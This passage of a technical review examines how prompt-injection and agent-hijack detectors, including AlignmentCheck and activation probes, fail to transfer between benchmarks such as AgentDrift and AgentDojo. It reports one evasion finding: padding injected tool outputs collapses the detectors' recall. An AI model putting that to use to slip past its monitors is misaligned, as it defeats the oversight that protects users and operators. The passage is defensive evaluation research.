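These verdicts depend heavily on a cut-off of 0.80, which could as easily have been 0.75. Abbasi and colleagues also acknowledge that they finished this part of their plan after they knew the results. The gaps are more convincing. Even the behaviour model gained about 0.26 from training on AgentDojo, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.32. Its features carried some signal on AgentDojo that the model did not learn from training on AgentDrift.

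The control also has a weakness, because it shows only that a design can predict the target's labels, and a design might do that without recognising a hijack.

### Templates in one benchmark, stock phrases in the other

The word model's strongest sign that an AgentDrift trace was not a hijack was the number 2026. It occurs in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces and 85% of those with a resisted attack, but in only 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. There is no reason for a hijack to remove the year, so Llama presumably wrote in a different style for each set of instructions it received. Removing all digits changed the word model's AUROC by at most 0.001, as did masking the names of people and companies, so the model must have had many other such signs.

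Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already found some of these patterns. The same invented web domain occurs in 29% of the injected texts, and 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. They attribute the patterns to the single worked example in each set of instructions and the generator's tendency to repeat itself. They also found that the fictional user often revealed the label, because parallel jobs had each drawn their own pool of users. A lookup table of users alone classified 86% of the test traces correctly. The leak had little effect on the detectors here, as no detector's AUROC fell measurably when Abbasi and colleagues kept the training and test users separate.

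Pinjari and Saint-Germain nevertheless concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve their benchmark, because a logistic regression on six surface features had an AUROC of only 0.734. The word model's 0.999 is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The low score shows that those six features do not reveal the label, but it is little evidence about the thousands of words that a text classifier can use. The published score of *DriftNet*, an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift, may also be partly due to these templates. The rebuilt version reached 0.973 in a similar test before it failed on AgentDojo, though Abbasi and colleagues make no claim about the original, which they could not run.

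AgentDojo has a simpler giveaway. Five fixed phrases from its attack templates occur in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones. For a rule that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

so searching for the five phrases gives (1 + 0.996 − 0) / 2, or 0.998. That is slightly higher than the best trained detector. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed. If those runs counted as harmless, the rule's false-positive rate would be about 88% and its AUROC about 0.56. It detects that somebody attacked the agent and has almost no information on whether the attack worked.

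*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports a similar problem in a dataset derived from AgentDojo, where every unsafe step carries the same marker tag. This is hardly the fault of Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo and intended others to keep adding new attacks.

The word model shows the clearest "failure of transfer", but it probably never could recognise hijacks. On AgentDojo it mostly learned to detect injected text, and on AgentDrift it learned Llama's templates. The control ruled out a broken target, and the content of the two benchmarks explained why success on one did not predict success on the other.

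The models that use no text also relied on a shortcut. In the behaviour model, the feature with the most weight was the average length of the tool outputs, with shorter outputs indicating a hijack. Llama wrote short outputs throughout AgentDrift's hijacked traces, even before the injection, although the injected outputs themselves are about twice as long as the average output. In AgentDojo, the hijacked traces have slightly longer outputs than the harmless ones, so this feature pushed the model's predictions in the wrong direction.

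An attacker could exploit this because they write the injected output. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to that output in each hijacked AgentDrift trace, the combined model's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not test whether an agent would still follow a padded injection.

They don't claim to know which difference between the benchmarks caused the failure, since many things changed at once, including whether a real agent produced the traces. They also tested only this pair of benchmarks, and only in one direction. Training on AgentDojo and testing on AgentDrift might have failed for other reasons, or failed less badly.

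### Why the monitor did better

AlignmentCheck could not use the five phrases or the length of the outputs, because tool outputs never enter its prompt. It has to judge whether an action serves the user's request, which is closer to what defines a hijack. Abbasi and colleagues think this may be why it worked on AgentDojo, but they note that their study design cannot prove it.

However, Meta may have refined the prompt with AgentDojo in mind. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the prompt on recorded AgentDojo runs with the model Llama 4 Maverick. It cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. If Meta adjusted the wording in response to such results, the scores of 0.930 and 0.934 are too optimistic.

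AgentDrift came out more than a year after the prompt, so nobody at Meta can have tuned the prompt to it. The monitor's AUROC is lower on AgentDrift, at 0.856 with Llama and 0.817 with Claude. A model of the same kind as Llama generated the AgentDrift traces, which may have raised the Llama figure, so 0.817 is perhaps the fairest estimate of how the prompt performs on a new benchmark. However, the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, and counting flagged steps is a crude way to rank traces.

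The monitor experiment was the only part of the study that Abbasi and colleagues planned fully in advance. They registered their predictions before the first call to either model. They correctly predicted that the monitor would beat every trained detector on AgentDojo. Masking every tool name lowered the Llama version's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765, although they had expected little effect. The monitor could therefore perform worse in practice when a tool has an uninformative name.

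### What new tools do to a ranking

New tools were an obvious possible cause of the failure on AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of the calls used a familiar tool (a tool coverage of 0.075). To study this factor alone, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names at test time, simulating an agent that had started to use unfamiliar tools.

With all tools known, the sequence model had the highest AUROC at 0.936, followed by the combined model at 0.879 and the behaviour model at 0.830. The behaviour model's score stayed the same as coverage fell because it has no tool-specific features. The combined model fell to 0.825 at a coverage of 0.48. At zero coverage, the combined model scored 0.787 and the sequence model 0.674, reversing the original order. The lines crossed between coverages of 0.78 and 0.48. A team that picked the best detector on familiar tools would therefore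 lose its advantage by the time it had replaced about half of them, and would have the worst of the three after replacing them all.

Holding out a whole domain had a similar effect, because each domain in AgentDrift has its own tools. In all five held-out domains, the behaviour model ranked above the combined model, which ranked above the sequence model. Testing on unseen tasks caused no measurable loss in performance. The tool-name version of Zavrak's detector lost 25.8 percentage points of AUROC on new tasks in RAS-Eval, but a new task there could bring different tools, whereas all AgentDrift tasks in a domain share one set.

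The combined model shows most clearly what goes wrong. Its score is a sum:

log-odds of a hijack = tool part + behaviour part + constant

The tool part is a weighted sum of the tool counts, which the model first standardises by subtracting each tool's average in the training data and dividing by its spread. If the agent uses only unknown tools, every count is zero, and standardisation turns each tool's zero into a negative number that is the same for every trace. The tool part then adds the same amount to the score of every such trace. In the held-out domains this amount was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the predicted odds of a hijack by 5.2 to 6.7 compared with a tool part of zero.

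Adding a fixed amount to every score in a domain can't change the order of its traces. The ranking gets worse because only the behaviour part is left to separate the traces, and its weights were trained to supplement the tool counts. Used alone, they rank traces less accurately than the weights of the behaviour model, which was trained without tool counts. The fixed amount also pushed many harmless traces over the threshold, raising the false-positive rate from 12–32% to 50–72%.

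The sequence model has an input for unknown tools, but no training trace contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned to use that input. The effect on its scores was even larger.

Hiding tools during training as well is a simple remedy for both problems. For the sequence model, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown-tool input 20% of the time, a form of dropout. This did not lower the AUROC on familiar tools, which was 0.943. With every tool hidden, the AUROC was 0.794, compared with 0.674 without dropout. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, whereas without dropout it rose to 74%. For the combined model, they added a copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. The model then ranked traces in held-out domains almost exactly as the behaviour model does.

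Even with dropout, the sequence model scored below the behaviour model in each of the five held-out domains. The reversal may be less common on other benchmarks. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools, and when Abbasi and colleagues held out parts of AgentDojo in the same way, the combined model did not consistently score below the behaviour model.

New tools cannot fully explain the failure on AgentDojo. The embedding and word models work from text and have no inputs that went unused in training. In the held-out AgentDrift domains, where every tool was new, the embedding model still had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 and the word model 0.98 or more. On AgentDojo, where a few tools were familiar, both dropped to about 0.5. The held-out domains also covered new subjects, but the same Llama model wrote them from the same instructions as the training domains. This fits the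 view that these two detectors relied on the templates, and it suggests that holding out a domain of a synthetic benchmark is a much weaker test than it appears.

Thresholds also failed because scores shifted between domains. The embedding model's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on the ordinary AgentDrift test to between 5% and 11% in three of the held-out domains. In the other two, banking and email, its recall fell to 35% and 62%, against a target of 80%. The model still ranked traces well in all five domains, but its scores had shifted in different directions. Abbasi and colleagues tried to reset thresholds with 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain, so that each detector would raise its usual number of alerts. This reduced the combined model's false alarms, but not to their original level. When they assumed an attack rate of 2%, the sequence model's recall with this method was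 12% to 27%.

### How many alerts would be right

Half of the AgentDrift test set consists of hijacks. To see what the detectors' alerts would be worth in use, Abbasi and colleagues put their recall and false-positive rates into the precision formula with a prevalence of 2%. The combined model has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At its frozen threshold it catches 77.1% of the hijacks and flags 19.2% of the harmless traces:

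precision = (0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

Out of 1,000 sessions, the detector would flag 203, and about 15 of those would be hijacks. An analyst would review 12 false alarms for each real hijack. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.6%. If the false-positive rate did not change and the prevalence of hijacks were 0.1%, one alert in 250 would be correct.

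The precision of 0.076 also depends on which harmless traces are in the test. The combined model flags 11.8% of the ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of the hard negatives. Its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless traces were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The published figure is in between because 27% of the harmless test traces are hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain set that share by choosing how many of each kind to generate. Nobody knows what the share would be in a real company's traffic, so a precision figure is close to meaningless without a description of the harmless cases.

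The word model flagged no harmless trace in the AgentDrift test, so its estimated precision is 1.0 when 2% of traces are attacks. The formula adjusts only for the rarity of attacks, so this estimate can still mislead if the model has learned the benchmark's templates.

On AgentDojo, the two versions of the monitor rank traces about equally well, but the Claude version's alerts are correct much more often. Under the released rule, the Llama version flags 90.0% of the hijacked traces and 17.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. The Claude version flags 88.3% of the hijacked traces and 3.8% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.320 at the same prevalence.

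The 0.320 is based on roughly 15 false alarms among the 392 harmless traces, and its confidence interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of the alarms came from Claude refusing to answer, which it did 174 times on the AgentDojo traces. The released software treats an answer it can't parse as an alert. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8%.

The Llama version does better than the Claude version on AgentDrift, the reverse of the AgentDojo result. The Claude version flags 31.3% of the harmless traces there, including hard negatives, and its precision at 2% is 0.054, compared with 0.073 for the Llama version. A security team that tested the two models on only one benchmark would therefore choose a different model depending on which benchmark it used.

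## Holding out each of eighteen prompt-attack datasets

Abbasi and colleagues used a single pair of benchmarks, so they could not show how much their result depended on the choice of target. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained a classifier on 17 of them, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. Accuracy on individual held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, so a test on only one of them could have given a result anywhere in that range.

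### Scoring prompts from a model's activations

These classifiers score a single input to a language model, which is less than a trace. Most inputs are just a prompt. Those from InjecAgent also include a tool call and the tool's response, with an injection inside the response. The label says whether the input is malicious, and nothing in the data shows whether an agent went on to obey it. (Other researchers have held out whole trace benchmarks in the same way.)

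The collection has about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, for instance through role play), injections hidden in emails or tables, and attempts to extract a secret password. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, use an identical system prompt about a password. Fomin merged them for this test because training on one would have revealed the system prompt used in the other. That leaves 17 held-out results.

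To classify an input, Fomin runs it through Llama-3.1-8B and records the final layer's 4,096 activations at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability that the input is malicious. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe.

Cross-validation splits the inputs at random, so the test inputs come from the same datasets as the training inputs. The official test splits that six datasets provide have the same weakness, and the AUROC on them was 0.997. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models:

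| Language model | Cross-validation | Datasets held out | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded figures in the last row differ by 16.9 points.) The cross-validation results did not indicate that the Qwen probes would lose about twice as much as the others. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose the layer for most of these models by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

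The loss also varied between datasets. For the six with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on the test split with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for SafeGuard (from 97.9% to 96.7%) and by 25.4 points for jayavibhav (from 94.5% to 69.1%), although the two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.

### What one held-out dataset would have shown

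The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on every held-out dataset, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool responses | 100% | 98.9% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 0% | 98.0% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 96.7% |
| SoftAge | Ordinary prompts | 0% | 95.1% |
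| 10k Prompts | Ordinary prompts | 0% | 92.4% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| Enron | Company emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 40% | 77.8% |
| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 37% | 77.7% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
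| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 50% | 69.1% |
| BIPIA | Mostly injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100% | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |

A paper that held out only Dolly could have reported 99.6% accuracy on unseen data. Dolly has no attacks, so this is equivalent to a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and a classifier that never raised an alert would have scored 100%. If the paper had held out only Mosscap, the median dataset, readers would have concluded that the probe catches about four in five attacks of a new kind. If it had held out only HarmBench, the same method would have seemed to fail, because it missed more than half of the harmful requests.

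Choosing a target by type of attack would not have helped much. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, yet recall was 90.8% on one and 42.8% on the other. Fomin found more variation within attack categories than between them.

Small technical choices also changed the results. When Fomin took the activations a few tokens later, just before the model started its answer, accuracy rose to 65.0% on HarmBench and fell to 29.1% on LLMail. With Qwen-3.5-2B in place of Llama, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

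Such outliers also occur with detectors other than probes. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a commercial detector, leaving out each of 16 public benchmarks in turn. The result on one benchmark, ilion-bench, was far below the average, which they attribute to its role-playing format.

### How a classifier recognises a dataset

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. For these eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Every Mosscap input, for example, starts with the same instruction to protect the same password. In cross-validation, a classifier could learn to flag that instruction and get every Mosscap case right without considering what the user asked. It cannot learn this when Mosscap is held out of training.

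To test how recognisable the datasets are, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset an input came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

This shows that the information is available, but not that an attack detector uses it. Datasets about passwords and company emails ought to be easy to tell apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of what probes react to. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful prompts but keep the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 75% to 91% of the rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the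 harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes flagged only 2% to 4%. So the probes were mostly reacting to how attacks in these datasets are worded. Wording was mostly enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in training, because the harmless ones were ordinary instructions that did not imitate attacks.

### Features whose weight depends on one dataset

Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret than raw activations. In the one for Llama there are 131,072 of them, with about 47 active at a time, and one seems to respond to toxic role play. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features to see which ones it relied on, then retrained it without each dataset. The retention of feature j is

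r_j = the minimum over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

where w_j is the feature's coefficient with all datasets in training and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with everything included, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without BIPIA and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. If no other dataset gives a lower ratio, the retention is 0.15, because the feature owes most of its weight to Mosscap.

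Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were clearly more active on malicious inputs than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack. The coefficient of one such feature fell to 3% of its original value when the jayavibhav dataset was held out.

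Some of these features may not be shortcuts. Apart from the small Gandalf set, Mosscap is the only dataset devoted to password extraction. A feature that detected password extraction would therefore also lose most of its weight without Mosscap, and the formula cannot distinguish it from one that detects Mosscap's formatting. The password-extraction feature would still be useful in practice, unlike the formatting feature, even though neither would transfer in this test.

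The 14 features do not explain the gap either. Removing all of them changed the average AUROC on held-out datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin thinks other features make up for the removed ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the loss.

### Remedies that made little difference

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on its training datasets. The table gives the change in results on held-out datasets, in percentage points.

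| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving inputs from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless inputs | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

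The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions barely changed accuracy (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify datasets also carry information about attacks. Some overlap is expected because the datasets contain different kinds of attack. The remedy raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so better-tuned versions of these methods might still work. The changes also seem to be measured in accuracy, which makes them hard to compare with an 8.4-point gap in AUROC.

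### Many training datasets or one

A detector trained on AgentDrift alone can learn only the habits of AgentDrift. In each of Fomin's tests, 16 datasets remain for training, which should make dataset-specific habits less useful. Wang and colleagues ran the narrower kind of test with the same Llama model, training each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset:

| | One malicious and one harmless dataset | All datasets except the target |
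|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests caught | 7.5% or 29.0% | 42.8% |
| AdvBench requests caught | 15.2% or 41.7% | 90.8% |
| False alarms on Dolly | 5.8% or 14.0% | 0.4% |

The two figures in the middle column are for different malicious training datasets. The studies used different classifiers and amounts of data, but broader training probably explains much of the improvement. A failure in a one-to-one test therefore does not show that the same design would fail after training on more sources.

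Broader training may also help because the training data include a dataset similar to the target. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests was 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench left out, against 71.1% with only one left out. The probe had evidently done well on AdvBench partly because it had trained on similar requests. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by a point or less, and on LLMail it raised accuracy by 9.9 points.

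Performance can drop much less on held-out datasets than Fomin found. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on 18 datasets and tested it on nine others. Its AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976. But the nine new datasets together contained just 376 malicious prompts, and a pooled score can hide a bad result on any one dataset.

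Leaving out datasets evaluates a method of building detectors rather than any one detector. Fomin's test uses 17 different classifiers, and a company would presumably deploy another one trained on all the datasets, leaving no unseen dataset to test it on.

### What pooling does to the AUROC

The figure of 0.912 pools the scores for all 17 held-out datasets. Based on the datasets' sizes, in about 98% of the pairs of one malicious and one harmless input, the two inputs come from different datasets and were therefore scored by different classifiers. The pooled figure is therefore not the chance that any one classifier ranks a pair correctly.

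Pooling can raise or lower the result. A password attack and a company email differ in so many ways that ranking them may be easier than ranking an attack and a harmless prompt from the same source, which would raise the result. But the classifiers may score on different scales, which could lower it. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes one reason for this. Leaving out malicious cases raises the share of harmless cases in the training data. Models tend to predict values near the average of their training data, so they give the held-out malicious cases lower scores. In the paper's tests on random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when single cases were left out.

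In Fomin's collection, the training data are 41% malicious without Mosscap and 52% without Dolly. This difference would lower the scores of Mosscap's attacks and raise those of Dolly's harmless instructions. Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in every training set, which should remove most of this effect, though the score scales may still differ between training sets for other reasons.

Fomin also looked only at datasets that contain both classes. The average gap was 12.5 points (range 3.4 to 22.2) without BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and 41.1 with it. One-class datasets therefore cannot fully explain the gap, although these gaps appear to be in accuracy, which also depends on the threshold. Within single datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. These figures are easier to interpret than the pooled one because each comes from one classifier and one source.

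### Copies and paraphrases

A held-out dataset is not really new if other datasets contain the same prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the inputs were exact duplicates across datasets, all from the harmless-only datasets. Copies of some held-out prompts could therefore have stayed in the training data and made false alarms look rarer than they would be on new text. Fomin expects the gap to widen without the duplicates, which seems right. No malicious prompt occurred in two datasets, so exact copies cannot have inflated recall.

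Paraphrases are harder to find. Goehausen and Sousa group prompts whose five-character sequences overlap by about 80% or more, but they acknowledge that this check would miss heavy rewording or translation. They also say that the pretraining data of modern language models almost certainly includes public injection datasets. Fomin's probe was not trained on HarmBench, but Llama, the model that supplied its activations, may have been if its pretraining data included such public datasets.

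### Whether the best detector stays the best

A team choosing between detectors may care less about the size of the loss than about which detector performs best. Fomin compared three classifiers built on Llama: the probe, a small neural network on the same activations, and the logistic regression on sparse-autoencoder features. The probe had the highest average accuracy, but it beat both of the others on only 3 of the 17 held-out datasets.

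Results are similarly mixed for transfers from one dataset to another. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a new detector was more accurate than a conventional classifier in 8 of 12 transfers, so a single transfer chosen at random would have had a one-in-three chance of favouring the conventional classifier.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, studied this question with three fixed external test sets. They trained their detectors on only 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset, chose thresholds using other prompts from the same sources, and then froze both. The first external set combines HarmBench attacks with ordinary instructions. In the second, the harmless prompts are hard negatives from NotInject. The third is a balanced version of Qualifire. The table gives macro-F1,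 averaged over three random splits of the training sources.

| Detector | Same sources as training | HarmBench and ordinary instructions | Injections and hard negatives | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.595 | 0.496 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Text embeddings plus hand-written rules | 0.843 | 0.726 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned small language model | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
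| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.637 |

A different detector does best on each external set, and none of them is RoBERTa, which did best on the training sources. DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa on the first set means little, because it is only 0.005, far less than the variation between splits. The embedding detector's win on Qualifire depends on the thresholds, since RoBERTa has the higher AUROC there (0.840 against 0.803).

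The word-frequency model's result is harder to dismiss. It came last on the training sources and the HarmBench set but first on the injection set, where it also had the highest AUROC, 0.923. Akinrele and Gowda think that the injections in that set contain tell-tale words. In both the injection set and the HarmBench set, the attacks and the harmless prompts come from different datasets, which is also a weakness of the Praetor evaluation.

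They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, without retraining it. Its macro-F1 was 0.724 on Qualifire, almost equal to the best result there, and 0.454 on the injections and hard negatives. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in that second set, it would catch 0.3% of the attacks.

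## Six trace benchmarks, each held out once

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, ran the same kind of test as Fomin, but on six benchmarks of complete agent traces. Their detector, TACIT, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.2 (out of 100) when all six benchmarks contributed training data, and 65.7 when they left the tested benchmark out of training. The strongest released guard model in their comparison, AgentDoG-4B, averaged 61.1 on the same traces. TACIT's held-out scores ranged from 48.3 to 89.4, so a test on only one benchmark could have made it look useless or excellent.

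### How TACIT scores a trace

TACIT works much like Fomin's probes, except that the language model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, reads a whole trace, including the tool descriptions.

The simplest version, called the probe, is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Its input combines the last token's activations with the average over all tokens, which gives 5,120 numbers for Qwen. An ensemble version averages several probes. The multi-layer version selects the most informative activations from many layers and trains classifiers on the combination. With Qwen, this version had the highest average both with and without training data from the target, and the figures above come from it.

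Three of the six benchmarks are R-Judge, ATBench and ASSEBench. TraceSafe's unsafe traces are altered versions of safe ones. OpenAgentSafety contains recorded runs of five agents using real tools. Jiao and Anderson produced the sixth set of traces by running Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as agents in AgentDojo.

| Benchmark | Traces | Unsafe | TACIT, trained on all six | TACIT, benchmark held out | AgentDoG-4B |
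|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 53% | 97.0 | 89.4 ± 2.5 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 48% | 86.5 | 48.3 ± 2.0 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 50% | 94.5 | 58.7 ± 3.1 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 53% | 89.8 | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 41% | 72.7 | 57.3 ± 2.8 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 18% | 76.9 | 56.2 ± 2.5 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | 86.2 | 65.7 ± 1.0 | 61.1 |

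The two TACIT columns use different test portions. The scores after training on all six benchmarks come from 1,900 traces that Jiao and Anderson had set aside, while the held-out scores cover all 9,487. Nobody retrained AgentDoG between the two tests, and it averaged 62.3 on the smaller portion and 61.1 on all the traces, so the change of portion probably explains little of TACIT's 20.5-point loss. Scores on single benchmarks are less stable. Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model for chat content, scored 32.2 on the 116 R-Judge traces in the smaller portion and 43.5 on the whole benchmark.

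A shortage of training data does not explain the loss either, since the held-out versions trained on about 7,900 traces on average, slightly more than the version trained on all six benchmarks. The scores from the version trained on all six also serve as a within-target control. TACIT can learn TraceSafe, since it scores 86.5 after training on part of that benchmark. Without that training it scores 48.3, while flipping a coin for each trace would score about 50.

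On AgentDojo, AgentDoG has a lower macro-F1 than a rule that never raises an alert. That rule scores 45.1 because 82% of the traces are safe.

### Six possible papers

If Jiao and Anderson had tested on only one of the six benchmarks, their conclusion would have depended on which one they chose. With Qwen, TACIT was slightly worse than AgentDoG on R-Judge and ATBench, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance, so "about equal" would be a fairer description. TACIT was better on the other four, including by 4.9 points on ASSEBench and 14.7 on AgentDojo. With Llama instead of Qwen, it was better on three benchmarks and worse on three.

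The average of 65.7 also describes the individual results poorly, because no benchmark's score is within six points of it. R-Judge and ASSEBench raise the average, and the other four scores are all below 60.

AgentDoG already had published results on R-Judge, ATBench and the safety part of ASSEBench. TACIT and AgentDoG both average 77.5 on these three benchmarks when all of ASSEBench is included, so TACIT's overall lead comes entirely from the other three. ATBench is hardly a new benchmark for AgentDoG, because the same pipeline produced both it and AgentDoG's training data.

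AgentDoG's score on ATBench is uncertain. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same guard on 1,000 ATBench traces and reported an F1 of 87.9 for the unsafe class. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe traces, that implies a macro-F1 of at least 86, compared with Jiao and Anderson's 61.3. The two teams prepared the traces differently and may have used different releases of the benchmark. If 86 is right, AgentDoG's average rises to about 65.2 and TACIT's lead nearly disappears.

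### Predicting a seventh benchmark

Jiao and Anderson report an average of 65.7 ± 1.0. They calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling the traces within each benchmark and recomputing the scores. The margin shows how much the average might change with other traces from the same six benchmarks, but not how TACIT would perform on a seventh.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work,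 notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Resampling traces covers this kind of uncertainty, since it treats them as a selection from many similar traces. A new benchmark is a bigger change, because it brings other tools, attacks and labels. The relevant quantity is how much scores vary between benchmarks. For TACIT's six held-out scores, the standard deviation is 16.9 points. A standard 95% prediction interval for one more score is

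mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of benchmarks, and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from few scores. For six benchmarks, t is 2.57, so the interval is 65.7 ± 47, or from about 19 to beyond 100. The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new benchmark, and 1/n represents the uncertainty in the mean. Adding traces to the existing benchmarks would reduce neither.

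A macro-F1 above 100 is impossible, so the formula's assumption of a bell-shaped distribution fits badly here. Calculating with log-odds, which keeps the result between 0 and 100, gives about 15 to 96. A simpler estimate needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. If the seventh benchmark came from the same source as the first six, each of the seven would be equally likely to have the lowest score and equally likely to have the highest, so the chance that the new score falls outside the first six's range of 48.3 to 89.4 would be two in seven.

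The standard deviation across benchmarks can't be calculated from a single benchmark, because the formula divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1. A study that used only R-Judge could have reported 89.4 ± 2.5, with no indication from R-Judge's 571 traces that the same method would score 48.3 on TraceSafe.

The comparison with AgentDoG has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a benchmark that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. TACIT leads by 4.6 points on average, and the standard deviation of the six differences is 6.5. The 95% interval for the average lead is −2.2 to 11.5, and the prediction interval for the lead on a seventh benchmark is −13.5 to 22.7.

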